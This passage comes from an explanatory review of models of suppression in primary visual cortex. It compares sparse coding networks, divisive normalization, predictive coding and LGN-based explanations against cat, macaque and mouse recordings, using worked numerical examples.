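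Units with larger receptive fields were much less suppressed by a surround, and Zhu and Rozell report a correlation of −0.89 between field size and suppression index. A possible reason is that the dictionary has few large elements, so few other units can describe a large pattern better than a unit with a large field. Zhu and Rozell knew of no direct counterpart to this result in recordings, but two sets of recordings are consistent with it. In one, cortical layers with larger receptive fields showed less suppression, and in the other, suppressed neurons had smaller fields than the rest. The correlation could also come partly from the edge of the patch, which leaves less room for a surround around a large field.

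### Stopping before the optimum

The close match in surround suppression across the population depends on stopping the network before it reaches the minimum of the sparse coding objective. When Zhu and Rozell let it settle on each grating without changing the other parameters, an unrealistically large share of the units became completely suppressed. They expected the same problem from any change that makes the responses sparser, such as raising λ, shortening the time constant or minimizing the objective with a conventional optimization program. Individual units would often still show the nonclassical effects, but too many would show strong suppression.

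The plaid example suggests why. Its vertical unit was still responding after two time constants and took about 30 to fall silent. A frame of 2.5 time constants ends while such a unit is only partly suppressed. Units have different competitors and settle at different speeds, so stopping early should also leave a wider range of suppression across the population.

Zhu and Rozell conclude that the sparse coding objective is enough to produce the effects, but that producing a realistic variety of units also requires a network with biological time constants. This is reasonable, since a neuron responding to a drifting grating has no time to settle either, but it weakens the claim that efficient coding alone explains the data. They give 10 to 100 milliseconds as the biological range for the time constant and use a value near the fast end. At 100 milliseconds, a frame would last less than a third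 of one time constant, and the network would be much farther from its optimum. They tuned the parameters once and then fixed them, so the population match is not a prediction from independently measured values. They also do not know whether another network that minimizes the same objective would fit as well.

The value of λ matters for similar reasons. In 2001, Jones and colleagues found surround suppression in most of the 105 macaque neurons they studied, unlike in the cat data. Zhu and Rozell reproduced that pattern by lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.05 and running the network for 1,000 steps. Another set of cat recordings showed that a parallel surround can strengthen the response to a faint center, and a unit in the network responded the same way when λ was 0.1. Zhu and Rozell speculate that different values of λ correspond to different species or levels of anesthesia, which is known to affect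 how sparse neural activity is. So far, though, they have chosen λ to fit known results. Recording from the same neurons under anesthesia and after waking would be a better test, because the model would have to account for both sets of responses by changing only λ.

Response timing is another way to check a model that depends on unfinished computation. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) simulates a related network with spiking units and compares its timing with recordings from V1. Both V1 neurons and the model's units respond sooner to higher-contrast gratings. The paper attributes the model's behavior mainly to a form of divisive normalization in its equations, so the result doesn't carry over to the LCA. But a similar experiment on the LCA would show whether the settling time that produces the right amount of suppression also produces the right delays.

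### Saturation and other sparsity penalties

The network's responses grow almost in proportion to contrast, whereas a real V1 neuron's response saturates, or levels off, as contrast rises. Zhu and Rozell left saturation out to isolate the effects of sparsity, and they expect that adding it would bring the expansion ratio closer to the recorded values.

Changing the form of the sparsity penalty is one way to make responses saturate. With the penalty λa, the response of a unit without competitors grows linearly with its drive once the drive exceeds λ. If the penalty instead rises faster as activity increases, each further increase in drive produces a smaller increase in response. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, take this approach in a network trained on natural images, and their units develop saturating responses. They measured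 how responses grew with contrast for gratings at the preferred and other orientations.

A different penalty would probably change the nonclassical effects as well. Zhu and Rozell expect the fit to population data to vary with the penalty, particularly if it forces more coefficients to be exactly zero. They also expect a larger dictionary to give sparser responses and more suppression. The numbers in the table therefore apply to one combination of penalty, dictionary and running time, and other sparse coding models may produce different ones.

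### Natural movies

Bars and gratings are convenient for experimenters, but the dictionary was not optimized for them. Del Giorno, Zhu and Rozell (2013) repeated the surround experiment with natural movies in *A sparse coding model of V1 produces surround suppression effects*. They masked each movie so that it covered either a unit's classical receptive field alone or an area two or three times as large.

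Earlier recordings found that the lifetime sparseness of V1 neurons increases when a natural movie extends into the surround. Lifetime sparseness is high if a neuron is silent most of the time and fires strongly at a few moments. Sparse coding minimizes activity across the population for each image separately. It doesn't require any particular unit to be silent most of the time, so an increase in lifetime sparseness is not built into the model.

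Lifetime sparseness nonetheless rose across the network's units when the movie grew from one field size to two. In an example unit, the wider view suppressed the response to some frames, strengthened it for others and made no significant difference for the rest. These results agree in direction with the animal recordings, although Del Giorno and colleagues give no population figures to compare. The variation from frame to frame is expected if units compete, since each frame activates different competitors.

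### Linking separate patches

None of these simulations explains how a distant surround affects a neuron. A larger patch might not help, because sparse coding could then learn a single long element for a long bar, whereas each V1 neuron receives input from only a small part of the image. Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019), in *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, therefore kept the elements small and let units in separate patches support one another.

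Capparelli and colleagues' basic model has two neighboring patches of 16 by 16 pixels that share a dictionary of 1,024 elements. Let a and a′ be the lists of coefficients for the left and right patches. The model reconstructs the left patch from a + Ca′ and the right patch from a′ + Cᵀa, where C is a matrix of links and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. Each entry in C measures how strongly an element in one patch implies an element in the other. For example, an edge in the left patch that reaches the shared border makes an aligned edge in the right patch more likely. The team learned C from natural images after learning the dictionary.

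Exact inference in this model would require units for the left patch to receive light from the right patch, so their inputs would no longer be local. Capparelli and colleagues therefore replaced the distant image in the equations with its reconstruction, which the network can compute from the activity of other units. This divides the units of each patch into input units, which receive light from their own patch, and context units, which combine the activity of these input units with signals from the other patch. The context units then compete with the input units through the usual overlaps, so a link that excites context units can increase the inhibition of input units.

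The learned links resemble long-range connections in the cortex. They are strongest between units with similar preferred orientations, and on average 26 percent stronger when the units' fields lie end to end than when they lie side by side. Units with similar fields inhibit each other within a patch but tend to excite each other across the border.

Capparelli and colleagues simulated size tuning with and without the links to measure what the links contribute. In cats, 44 percent of neurons had a suppression index below 0.1. Among the model's input units, the share was 64 percent without links and 38 percent with them, so the links brought the model much closer to the recordings. Most context units, unlike the input units, became less suppressed with the links.

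The links also helped the model reproduce the effects of contrast. In some cat neurons, a high-contrast surround strengthens the response to a low-contrast center of the same orientation but weakens the response to a high-contrast one. The model's context units reproduced this switch, and the share of suppressed units rose with center contrast much as it did in the recordings. When Capparelli and colleagues removed the links, that rise largely disappeared. Zhu and Rozell had to lower λ to obtain this kind of facilitation, whereas the linked model produced it with the same parameters it used for size tuning.

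The model also reproduces differences among neurons. A surrounding ring suppresses some cat neurons equally at every orientation, and others most when it is parallel to the center. It suppresses a third group most when the two orientations differ slightly, and less when they are the same. Capparelli and colleagues found all three types among the model's units. The model still agreed with recordings when they surrounded the central patch with four others instead of one.

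The model leads to several predictions that experimenters could check:

- The sign and strength of the influence between two neurons should depend on how the light and dark regions of their fields line up.
- Neurons whose preferred orientations are mirror images, such as 30 degrees to the left and right of the reference axis, should have stronger connections than chance would give. Earlier studies reported connections only by the difference between two orientations, which would hide this pattern.
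- Surround effects should differ between cortical layers if input units and context units sit in different layers. This might explain why one group of experimenters found strong facilitation from perpendicular surrounds and another found only moderate effects.

The third prediction is hard to make precise because Capparelli and colleagues could not determine which layers the two populations correspond to. They describe two possible circuits, one that links patches through connections within V1 and one that links them through higher visual areas. They also found it hard to separate the effects of the sparse code from those of the network that computes it, because their gratings drifted and the network never reached a steady state.

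Both this model and the LCA also let a single unit excite some units and inhibit others, while a cortical neuron generally does only one or the other. Capparelli and colleagues point to earlier networks that had a separate inhibitory population and still learned elements like V1 receptive fields, but they think extending those networks to linked patches may be difficult. In *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025) instead built a spiking model of V1 from observed properties of neural responses and synaptic plasticity, to see whether sparse coding would arise without being imposed.

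### Learning which units belong together

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, take a more general approach to long-range influence. Ordinary sparse coding charges for each unit's activity separately, as if the features of an image occurred independently. They add a term to the cost for each pair of units, ½ Σ Mᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ, and learn the matrix M along with the dictionary. A negative entry makes it cheaper for two units to be active together. In the network's equations, the overlap Gᵢⱼ then becomes

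Gᵢⱼ + kMᵢⱼ

where k is a weight that depends on how noisy the image is. Two units whose elements do not overlap can now excite or inhibit each other directly.

Yun and colleagues trained the network to remove noise from natural images. The learned matrix M linked units with similar orientations along a shared line, much as C does in the model with separate patches. To test whether the links mattered, they trained a second network with every entry of M fixed at zero. This second network removed noise less well and filled empty regions with edges that were not in the original image.

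When the image is clear, k is small and overlap dominates, so similar units mostly compete. As noise increases, k grows and the learned excitatory links gain influence. Yun and colleagues therefore predict that a surround should switch from suppressing a neuron's response to strengthening it when a stimulus is faint or noisy, mainly along a line that matches the neuron's preferred orientation. They cite recordings in which lowering the contrast reversed the surround's effect.

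Their evidence comes from slightly disturbing one active unit and tracking how the change spreads to others. They did not repeat Zhu and Rozell's size-tuning and masking experiments. The network also receives the noise level as a separate input, and noise and low contrast are different properties of an image. An experiment that varied noise and contrast independently could show which one reverses the surround's effect in V1.

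## The case for gain control and prediction error

Zhu and Rozell's network matched the recordings least well on cross-orientation suppression, and its responses do not level off as contrast rises. Divisive normalization, which divides each cell's response by the pooled activity of a population, produces both the suppression and the leveling off in one step. In predictive coding, the other main rival, end-stopping comes from neurons that signal errors in a prediction. Both accounts are older than Zhu and Rozell's, and together they explain most of the same effects.

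### A shared divisor

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, argued that linear filters with simple output curves fall short of a complete explanation of V1 responses, and proposed a modified model that adds a stage of division. Let bᵢ be the output of cell i's filter, which corresponds to the feedforward drive in sparse coding. A common form of the model is

rᵢ = γ bᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ bⱼⁿ)

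where the sum runs over the whole population, including cell i. The constant γ sets the ceiling of the response, n sets how steeply the response rises, and σ sets how large the pooled drive must be before the division has much effect. In the sparse coding example with three elements, a mask suppressed the vertical unit only because the dictionary contained a plaid. Normalization needs no such competitor, because the mask only has to add to the sum.

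As an invented example, let γ = 1, n = 2 and σ = 0.2, and suppose the population has one cell for vertical gratings and one for horizontal gratings. Each cell's drive equals the contrast of its own grating. The table gives the vertical cell's response with and without a horizontal mask of contrast 0.4.

| Contrast of vertical grating | Response without mask | Response with mask | Share of response lost |
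|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 19% |

Without the mask, responses saturate as contrast increases. Doubling the contrast from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the response by 2.5, while doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the response by less than a fifth.

The mask alone evokes no response from the vertical cell, since the numerator is zero, but it adds 0.16 to the denominator. This has the same effect as raising σ from 0.2 to about 0.45, so the vertical grating needs 2.2 times the contrast to evoke the same response. Cat neurons behave similarly. A perpendicular mask shifts their curve of response against the logarithm of contrast to the right in recordings by Bonds, which *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* (Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001) uses for comparison.

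The cat neurons in Zhu and Rozell's comparison likewise lost most of their response to a faint grating but a much smaller share of their response to a strong one. The constants in the example are arbitrary and were not fitted to these neurons, but a single divisor is enough to produce the pattern.

Normalization also keeps the width of orientation tuning constant as responses saturate. If the pool covers all orientations evenly, turning a grating changes a cell's own drive but not the sum. With n equal to 2, an orientation that produces half the maximum drive therefore produces a quarter of the peak response at every contrast. If the divisor instead included only the cell's own drive, the response to the best orientation would saturate first, and responses to other orientations would catch up as contrast increased. With the same constants, the response at half drive would then rise from 29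 percent of the peak at a contrast of 0.1 to 85 percent at a contrast of 0.8.

### Pools that favor similar features

With an evenly weighted pool, stripes around the classical receptive field would suppress a cell equally whether they ran parallel or perpendicular to its preferred orientation. In recordings, however, parallel stripes usually suppress it more. Schwartz and Simoncelli addressed this by deriving the pool's weights from natural images.

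They passed images through pairs of filters and compared the outputs. The two outputs could be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, because the spread of one grew with the size of the other. Near a strong edge, for instance, both filters tend to respond strongly, though knowing the sign of one response does not help to predict the sign of the other. White noise produced no such dependence. Dividing each squared output by the variance that its neighbors predict largely removes the dependence, which gives

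rᵢ = bᵢ² / (σ² + Σ wⱼᵢ bⱼ²)

where wⱼᵢ is large if filter j is a good guide to the variance of filter i. Schwartz and Simoncelli estimated these weights from ten images and then held them fixed. To match individual neurons, they adjusted only σ and the overall scale of the response.

The model reproduced cross-orientation suppression, contrast-invariant tuning, and the stronger suppression by parallel surrounds. Parallel surrounds suppress more because edges in natural scenes tend to continue along smooth contours, which gives neighboring filters of the same orientation larger weights. The model's preferred grating size shrank at high contrast, as it does in macaques, because σ dominates the divisor at low contrast and the surround dominates it at high contrast.

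A calculation shows the change in size. Suppose that widening a patch raises a cell's drive by 10 percent and also drives one surrounding filter at the full contrast, with σ still 0.2 and both filters weighted 1. The wider patch lowers the response from 0.96 to 0.54 at a contrast of 1, but raises it from 0.059 to 0.066 at a contrast of 0.05.

Schwartz and Simoncelli compared their model with typical single cells, so their results don't show whether it reproduces the variety across a population. In their model, the surround can only suppress a filter's response. They suggest that disinhibition might explain some cases in which a surround strengthens a response, but their model cannot produce disinhibition because the divisor uses each filter's drive before normalization. A suppressed filter therefore still suppresses its neighbors just as much. In sparse inference, by contrast, a unit that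 stops responding also stops inhibiting the others.

Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, learned the normalization pool from neural responses instead of images. They fitted a model to the responses of 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed natural images and textures, each shown for 60 milliseconds. The model learned a set of filters and how strongly each filter's output divides the outputs of the others. The images mainly covered the classical receptive field, so the results concern suppression within the field and provide little evidence about surrounds.

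Burg and colleagues scored each model by the share of explainable variance it captured, which leaves out variation between repeats of the same image. The normalization model captured 49.6 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for a version with filters but no division and 52.3 percent for a three-layer neural network. Adding division closed about half of the gap between the filter-only version and the neural network. In simulated experiments with plaids, the normalization model showed cross-orientation suppression in some cells, while the version without division did not show it clearly.

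Oriented features in the learned pool mostly normalized features of similar orientation, whereas the textbook account describes a broad pool. A model whose pool ignored orientation closed 41 percent of the gap, compared with 52 percent for the selective pool. The difference was only about 0.6 percentage points of explainable variance, though it was statistically significant.

Human brain imaging also gives evidence against the broad pool. In *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023) found that such a pool could not explain the relative responses to straight, parallel contours and curved ones. These results bring normalization closer to sparse inference, in which units with overlapping elements compete most strongly. They don't show whether the suppression is divisive or subtractive, since Burg and colleagues did not fit a sparse coding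 model to the same neurons.

### Error units

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 that end-stopped neurons signal what feedback from a higher area has failed to predict. In their model, units at the first level represent a small patch of the image, with activities r. Units at a second level see a larger region and send back a prediction of those activities, rᵗᵈ. A separate set of error units at the first level computes the difference

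e = r − rᵗᵈ

and passes it up to correct the second level's estimate.

The network learned from natural images, where a short piece of edge usually belongs to a longer one. The second level therefore predicts the first level's activity well when the bar is long, and the error units barely respond. When a short bar appears alone, the prediction is less accurate and the error units respond more. The units that represent the bar can stay active in both cases.

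In Rao and Ballard's simulations, 28 of 32 error units were end-stopped, meaning long bars reduced their response by more than half. When they switched off the feedback, only 5 remained end-stopped. In another simulation, a surrounding grating of the same orientation suppressed an error unit by 85 percent, while one of a different orientation raised its response by 19 percent. The statistics of natural images determined these results, and Rao and Ballard did not tune the model to recordings.

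Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, describe its proponents' current version of the theory. They place the error units in the upper cortical layers 2 and 3, which send signals to higher areas, and the units that represent the image in the deeper layers 5 and 6. They reject the common objection that many neurons keep firing when a stimulus is predictable. Under the theory, the representing neurons should keep firing because their activity is needed to produce the prediction. This reply is fair, but it means that a recording can test the theory only if the experimenter can tell which kind of neuron it came from.

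Jiang and Rao support the model by comparing it with a neuron in the upper layers of cat V1 that lost its end-stopping when experimenters inactivated layer 6. The neuron behaved much like the simulation without feedback, but layer 6 is part of V1, so the experiment did not directly cut off a higher area. Rao and Ballard also cited recordings in anesthetized monkeys in which inactivating higher visual areas increased the responses of lower-area neurons to surround stimuli. These recordings are more direct evidence that feedback plays a role, but they do not establish that it carries predictions.

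### Prediction by division

Spratling (2011), in *A single functional model accounts for the distinct properties of suppression*, combines prediction with division, and assigns the effects to different units. The model has prediction units, which stand for V1 simple cells, and error units, which compare the input with the prediction units' reconstruction of it. The error is a ratio instead of a difference. Leaving out small constants, the model repeats two steps:

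error at each input = input / reconstruction

new activity = old activity × weighted sum of errors

An error above 1 means the reconstruction is too weak at that point, so any prediction unit that covers the point becomes more active. An error below 1 makes those units less active. Units that share inputs compete because each reduces the errors that the others receive.

The four-pixel image from the end-stopping example illustrates this. Suppose a short unit covers the middle two pixels, a long unit covers all four, and each responds to the average error over its pixels. Both start at 0.5, and a bar of brightness 1 fills the row. The reconstruction is 0.5 on the outer pixels and 1 on the middle ones, so the errors are 2 and 1. The long unit rises to 0.75 and the short unit stays at 0.5. The reconstruction is now too strong in the middle, so the error there drops to 0.8 and the short unit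 falls to 0.4. After ten rounds, the short unit has fallen to 0.15 and the long unit has reached 0.92. If the bar covers only the middle pixels, the short unit instead climbs to almost 1.

This is explaining away, done by division. It occurs in the units that represent the image, as in sparse coding, whereas in Rao and Ballard's model end-stopping occurs in the error units. In a 2010 paper, Spratling had used the model to reproduce orientation tuning, cross-orientation and surround suppression, and both facilitation and inhibition by flanking patterns. Spratling specified the filters rather than learning them, and repeated the same set of 32, with eight orientations and four phases, at every pixel.

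The 2011 paper addresses the argument that surround suppression and cross-orientation suppression behave too differently to share a mechanism. For example, suppression in V1 began after about 43 milliseconds on average with an overlaid mask, and after about 61 with a surround. In the model, these delays were 0.2 and 2.9 iterations. Across eight such delays, including those for the onset and end of responses, the model's values correlated with the recorded ones at 0.91. Competition in the model's cortex produced surround suppression, while cross-orientation suppression also depended on saturation in its LGN.

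The correlation shows that different delays do not necessarily mean entirely separate mechanisms. It does not determine how long the delays are, because the model does not include the transmission time between the eye and V1, and its iterations have no set length in milliseconds.

### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Units that show the effects | How suppression acts | Source of the suppression |
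|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse inference | Coefficient units | Subtraction | Active units with overlapping elements |
| Normalization, Heeger | Units with normalized filter outputs | Division | A broad pool |
| Normalization, Schwartz and Simoncelli | Units with normalized filter outputs | Division | Filters that predict the unit's variance in natural images |
| Rao and Ballard's predictive coding | Error units | Subtraction | Feedback from units with larger fields |
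| Predictive coding, Spratling | Prediction units | Division of the input | Units that share inputs |

Subtraction and division predict different responses to strong masks. In the sparse coding example, a mask at full contrast silenced the vertical unit. Under normalization, the response shrinks as the mask's contrast rises but never reaches zero, unless a threshold follows the division. The recordings in *The geometry of masking in neural populations* include cells whose responses a mask silenced, only weakened, or strengthened. A purely suppressive divisor cannot produce the strengthening.

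The contrast of the test grating is less useful for telling the accounts apart. Both subtraction and division remove a larger share of a weak response than of a strong one, so the trend in the cat recordings is compatible with either. The amount of suppression favors normalization over the network that Zhu and Rozell tested, but this depends on the penalty and dictionary they chose.

### How far the equations agree

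Sparse coding and predictive coding are more similar than they appear in the table. With inhibition, each unit in the LCA is driven by how well its element matches the part of the image that the other units leave unexplained. That unexplained part is a kind of prediction error. A circuit could compute the match through connections between the units or through a separate layer of error neurons, and get the same coefficients either way.

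Lian and Burkitt show that sparse coding and predictive coding are exactly equivalent in a network with one layer for errors and one for responses, provided that the prediction is a linear function of the responses and learning keeps each element at a fixed length. The two theories then have the same objective function, response equations and learning rule. Jiang and Rao likewise treat sparse coding as predictive coding with a single level and a preference for sparse activity.

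Rao and Ballard's model and ordinary sparse coding can use the same equations to encode a patch and still predict that different neurons stop responding to a long bar. In Rao and Ballard's model, these end-stopped units compare first-level activity with a prediction from a second level, which ordinary sparse coding doesn't have.

Lian and Burkitt also looked for a link with normalization. For one unit with input x, they take the normalized response to be

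s = γxⁿ / (ρⁿ + xⁿ)

where ρ is the input that gives half the maximum response. In sparse coding with a single unit of weight 1, the response settles where x − s equals the slope of the sparsity penalty, H(s), which is the extra cost of a little more activity. Solving the normalization formula for x therefore gives the slope that makes the two models agree:

H(s) = ρ(γ/s − 1)^(−1/n) − s

With γ = 3, ρ = 2 and n = 2, an input of 2 gives a response of 1.5 and a slope of 0.5. An input of 10 gives a response of 2.88 and a slope of 7.12. The slope grows without limit as the response approaches 3, which makes the response saturate.

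The exact match is for a single unit, which has no neighbors in its pool, so it covers contrast saturation but not suppression by a mask or a surround. Lian and Burkitt show that with many units, each normalized response to a fixed image still follows a curve of the same form as contrast rises. But the curve's constants depend on the image and on the other units' weights. Lian and Burkitt found no straightforward formula for a penalty that would reproduce a given normalization model.

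To obtain saturating responses, they therefore designed a penalty whose slope levels off at moderate activity and then climbs steeply. The network still learned elements that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. Responses saturated in the 37 units they analyzed, whose fields lay well inside the image patch, and a normalization curve fitted the example they show well. When they removed the penalty after training, the example unit's response became linear. Three other versions of the penalty gave different curves, and together the four covered much of the variety in recordings from cat V1.

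The simulation shows that a sparse code can saturate and still learn realistic elements, which removes one objection to Zhu and Rozell's model. It does not explain why neurons saturate, because Lian and Burkitt built the ceiling into the penalty. In their model, the ceiling depends on each unit's own activity, while under normalization it depends on the activity of the pool. Saturation within each unit tends to broaden orientation tuning at high contrast, as in the calculation above, unless competition counteracts it. Lian and Burkitt tested only single gratings, without masks or surrounds, so it is unknown whether their penalty would bring cross-orientation suppression closer to the recorded strength.

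### Prediction over time

Much of the recent evidence for predictive coding comes from experiments that test whether V1 predicts what will come next. In Rao and Ballard's simulations, by contrast, a higher level predicts activity at a lower level while the image stays still.

Jiang and Rao describe several experiments in which mice ran on a treadmill while the scene in front of them moved at a matching speed. In one, the scene sometimes stopped for a second, and 13 percent of the recorded neurons responded mainly to these halts. In a later experiment that compared layers, the halts excited 17 of 32 neurons in the upper layers but only 1 of 14 in the deeper layers. This fits the proposal that upper layers signal prediction errors. But the animal's own movement generated the expectation, so the result does not show that the same neurons compare a bar with its surroundings.

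In *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1*, Peterka, Imai and colleagues (2026) tested expectations about sequences. Mice repeatedly saw four gratings of one orientation followed by a fifth of another (AAAAB). B differs from the gratings just before it but is predictable from the whole sequence. The team then occasionally replaced B with a new orientation, C, or with another A. They recorded from upper-layer neurons and compared the responses with those to the same gratings in random sequences.

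The unexpected C evoked a stronger response than it did in random sequences, while the predictable B did not. Early in training, B had also evoked an enhanced response, but this faded after about seven sequences. In separate recordings of electrical activity in V1, suppressing the anterior cingulate area, a frontal region that sends feedback to V1, abolished the enhanced response to C. These results support the idea that expectations from higher areas reach V1.

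Other results fit predictive coding less well. B was fully predictable, but the response to it was no weaker than in random sequences, so there was no sign that feedback had subtracted a prediction. An unexpected fifth A evoked a weaker response than A did in random sequences, although the theory predicts an error signal. Peterka and colleagues suggest that neurons had already adapted to A, or that the mice did not keep count of the gratings. They propose that feedback amplifies responses to surprising stimuli instead of suppressing responses to expected ones, which would make it a form of gain control.

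An earlier study by Westerberg and colleagues obtained similar responses to B and to the extra A but concluded that only the immediately preceding stimuli shape V1 responses. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Their study compared B with a B that followed other Bs, and adaptation would have weakened the response to the latter. Peterka and colleagues' random sequences largely avoid this problem, and their test with C separates surprise from repetition better than an extra A does. Only about 10 percent of active neurons showed the enhancement for C, however.

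None of these experiments lengthened a bar or widened a grating, so they provide only indirect evidence about end-stopping and surround suppression. A more direct test would silence the higher visual areas while lengthening a stationary bar beyond a neuron's receptive field. Rao and Ballard's model predicts that most end-stopping in the upper layers would disappear, but if competition within V1 causes end-stopping, much of it would remain.

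## The case that suppression begins before the cortex

Most of the accounts so far attribute suppression to cortical neurons, but a mask might instead weaken the signal before it reaches V1. That signal comes from the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay in the thalamus between the retina and V1. If the LGN's limits weaken the signal enough, cross-orientation suppression doesn't require competition among cortical neurons. Supporters of this view make a related argument about contrast-invariant tuning.

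### How a plaid weakens the input to V1

In Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 model, a simple cell gets its orientation preference from the arrangement of its inputs. LGN relay cells have round receptive fields and, in this model, no preferred orientation. The simple cell adds up the responses of relay cells whose fields lie in a row and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe and Ferster, 2008) uses this model to explain cross-orientation suppression in cats.

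When a vertical grating drifts across a vertical row of relay cells, it brightens and darkens all their fields together, so their summed response swings widely. A horizontal grating reaches the fields one after another, so rises in some cells cancel falls in others and the sum hardly changes. In a plaid, which contains both gratings, the bright stripes coincide at some points and later the dark stripes do, so the light there varies twice as much as with one grating. At other points, the bright stripes of one grating always meet the dark stripes of the other, so the light stays constant.

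As an invented example, suppose a simple cell adds the firing rates of two relay cells, A and B, and has a threshold of 25 spikes per second. Each relay cell fires at 10 spikes per second at rest. For every 10 percent of contrast, its rate swings a further 5 spikes per second above and below that level. The two gratings each have a contrast of 20 percent, and they reinforce each other at cell A and cancel at cell B.

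| Stimulus | Rate of cell A | Rate of cell B | Summed input | Peak above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical grating alone | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20, in step with A | 0 to 40 | 15 |
| Horizontal mask alone | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20, out of step with A | 20 | 0 |
| Plaid, linear relay cells | −10 to 30 | 10 | 0 to 40 | 15 |
| Plaid, with rectification | 0 to 30 | 10 | 10 to 40 | 15 |
| Plaid, with rectification and saturation | 0 to 22 | 10 | 10 to 32 | 7 |

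If the relay cells were linear, the mask would make no difference, because cell A's larger swing would make up for cell B's steady rate. Rectification upsets this balance by stopping firing rates from falling below zero, which cuts off the bottom of cell A's swing. Saturation also upsets it by limiting the swing, in this example to 12 spikes per second in either direction, so cell A peaks at 22 instead of 30.

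The simple cell's threshold then magnifies the loss. The input's peak falls by a fifth, but the part above the threshold falls by more than half. In this case, rectification narrows the input's swing without lowering its peak, so saturation accounts for the whole drop in firing.

As in cats, the mask suppresses responses to low-contrast gratings more than responses to high-contrast ones. It reduces the response to a vertical grating by 60 percent at 10 percent contrast, but by only 11 percent at 40 percent contrast.

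### Recordings inside cat neurons

In 2006, Priebe and Ferster recorded inside cat neurons and reported that adding a mask reduced both the inhibition and the excitation that a simple cell receives. If neurons tuned to other orientations inhibited the cell, the mask should have increased inhibition. Weaker input from the LGN would reduce both, since it would excite the simple cell and the inhibitory neurons around it less.

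Their review adds that a perpendicular grating evokes little inhibition even when shown alone. A cell's membrane conductance increases as synaptic channels open. The preferred grating raises it by 100 percent or more, while a perpendicular grating rarely raises it by more than 25 percent.

These findings are a problem for the LCA if its equations describe a literal circuit. In the three-element plaid example, the drive to the vertical unit stays constant while inhibition from the plaid unit grows, but the recordings show a loss of excitation. A cortical explanation is still possible. In the stabilized supralinear network, a model with strong connections among excitatory and inhibitory cortical neurons, a mask suppresses both kinds of neuron, so a cell could lose excitation and inhibition together.

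### Masks that barely drive V1

In *Suppression without Inhibition in Visual Cortex*, Freeman, Durand and colleagues (2002) tested the cortical explanation with masks that excite the LGN but hardly excite V1. In cats, LGN cells commonly respond well to gratings drifting at more than 20 cycles per second, whereas the responses of V1 neurons fell to half their maximum at 7.5 cycles per second on average.

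Fast masks nevertheless suppressed V1 neurons. Across 44 neurons, the median drift rate at which suppression fell to half its maximum was 19.6 cycles per second. The true median is higher, because in 26 of the neurons suppression was still above half its maximum at the fastest rate tested.

In a second experiment, Freeman and colleagues showed a grating for long enough that V1 neurons adapted to it. Earlier studies had found that LGN cells hardly adapt in this way. Adapting to the preferred grating reduced the V1 neurons' maximum response by a factor of 1.6 and more than doubled the contrast they needed to reach half their maximum. If such neurons supplied the suppression, adapting them to the mask should have weakened the suppression. Its strength did not change consistently across 30 neurons, and the median change was 1 percent.

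Freeman and colleagues then looked for suppression in the LGN. They measured the factor by which a mask of 50 percent contrast raised the contrast a cell needed to reach half its maximum response. The median was 1.61 in 16 LGN cells and 2.95 in the V1 neurons. The LGN therefore showed some suppression, but apparently too little to explain the suppression in V1.

Freeman and colleagues proposed that the rest comes from synaptic depression, in which a synapse transmits less after recent activity. The mask drives the same relay cells as the preferred grating, so it would weaken their synapses onto the V1 neuron. In a simulation without saturation in the LGN, depression alone produced suppression that acted like division.

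Li, Thompson and colleagues (2006) later found, in *Origins of Cross-Orientation Suppression in the Visual Cortex*, that V1 neurons recover from a mask too quickly for synaptic depression to cause the suppression. They also found that LGN responses consistently saturate as contrast rises. They concluded that this saturation, together with rectification in the LGN and the spike threshold in V1, can account for most cross-orientation suppression.

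The threshold could also explain why suppression looks stronger in V1 than in the LGN, since it magnifies small losses of input. But it less easily explains experiments by Nelson, cited by Freeman and colleagues, in which flashed bars, unlike drifting gratings, caused strong suppression in V1 and none in the LGN.

### The timing of suppression

Smith, Bair and Movshon (2006), in *Dynamics of Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, compared how quickly suppression begins when the second pattern lies inside or outside the classical receptive field. To test suppression from inside the field, they showed a random sequence of four images: a blank screen, the preferred grating, a perpendicular mask, and both gratings together. Each image typically lasted 80 or 160 milliseconds. This let them measure how soon a neuron's firing changed after either grating appeared or disappeared. They recorded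 from complex cells because these respond more steadily to drifting gratings, which makes such changes easier to time.

| Change in the image | Mean time until firing changed, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Preferred grating disappears | 30.1 |
| Mask disappears | 40.9 |
| Mask appears | 42.5 |
| Preferred grating appears | 50.0 |

Suppression by the mask began about 6 milliseconds before an ordinary response would have started. In the same neurons, suppression by the surround began about 12 milliseconds later than suppression by the mask. Neurons strongly suppressed by one did not tend to be strongly suppressed by the other. Smith and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of suppression have different mechanisms, and that feedback from higher visual areas is too slow to explain the effect of the mask.

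These measurements don't establish that inhibitory circuits have no time to act, although Priebe and Ferster cite them as evidence for this. Smith and colleagues treat the response to the grating's disappearance as the best measure of when signals first reach a neuron, because firing can fall at once, while a silent neuron needs time to reach its threshold. Suppression begins 13.5 milliseconds after that response, which they consider long enough for local inhibition. The delay is also hard to explain with a purely excitatory feedforward model, which predicts that a mask should reduce firing as quickly as removing the grating does.

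But the inhibitory neurons in such a circuit would have to reach threshold very quickly, respond to fast gratings and resist adaptation. Smith and colleagues knew of no reports of such neurons in V1, although electrodes might rarely pick them up.

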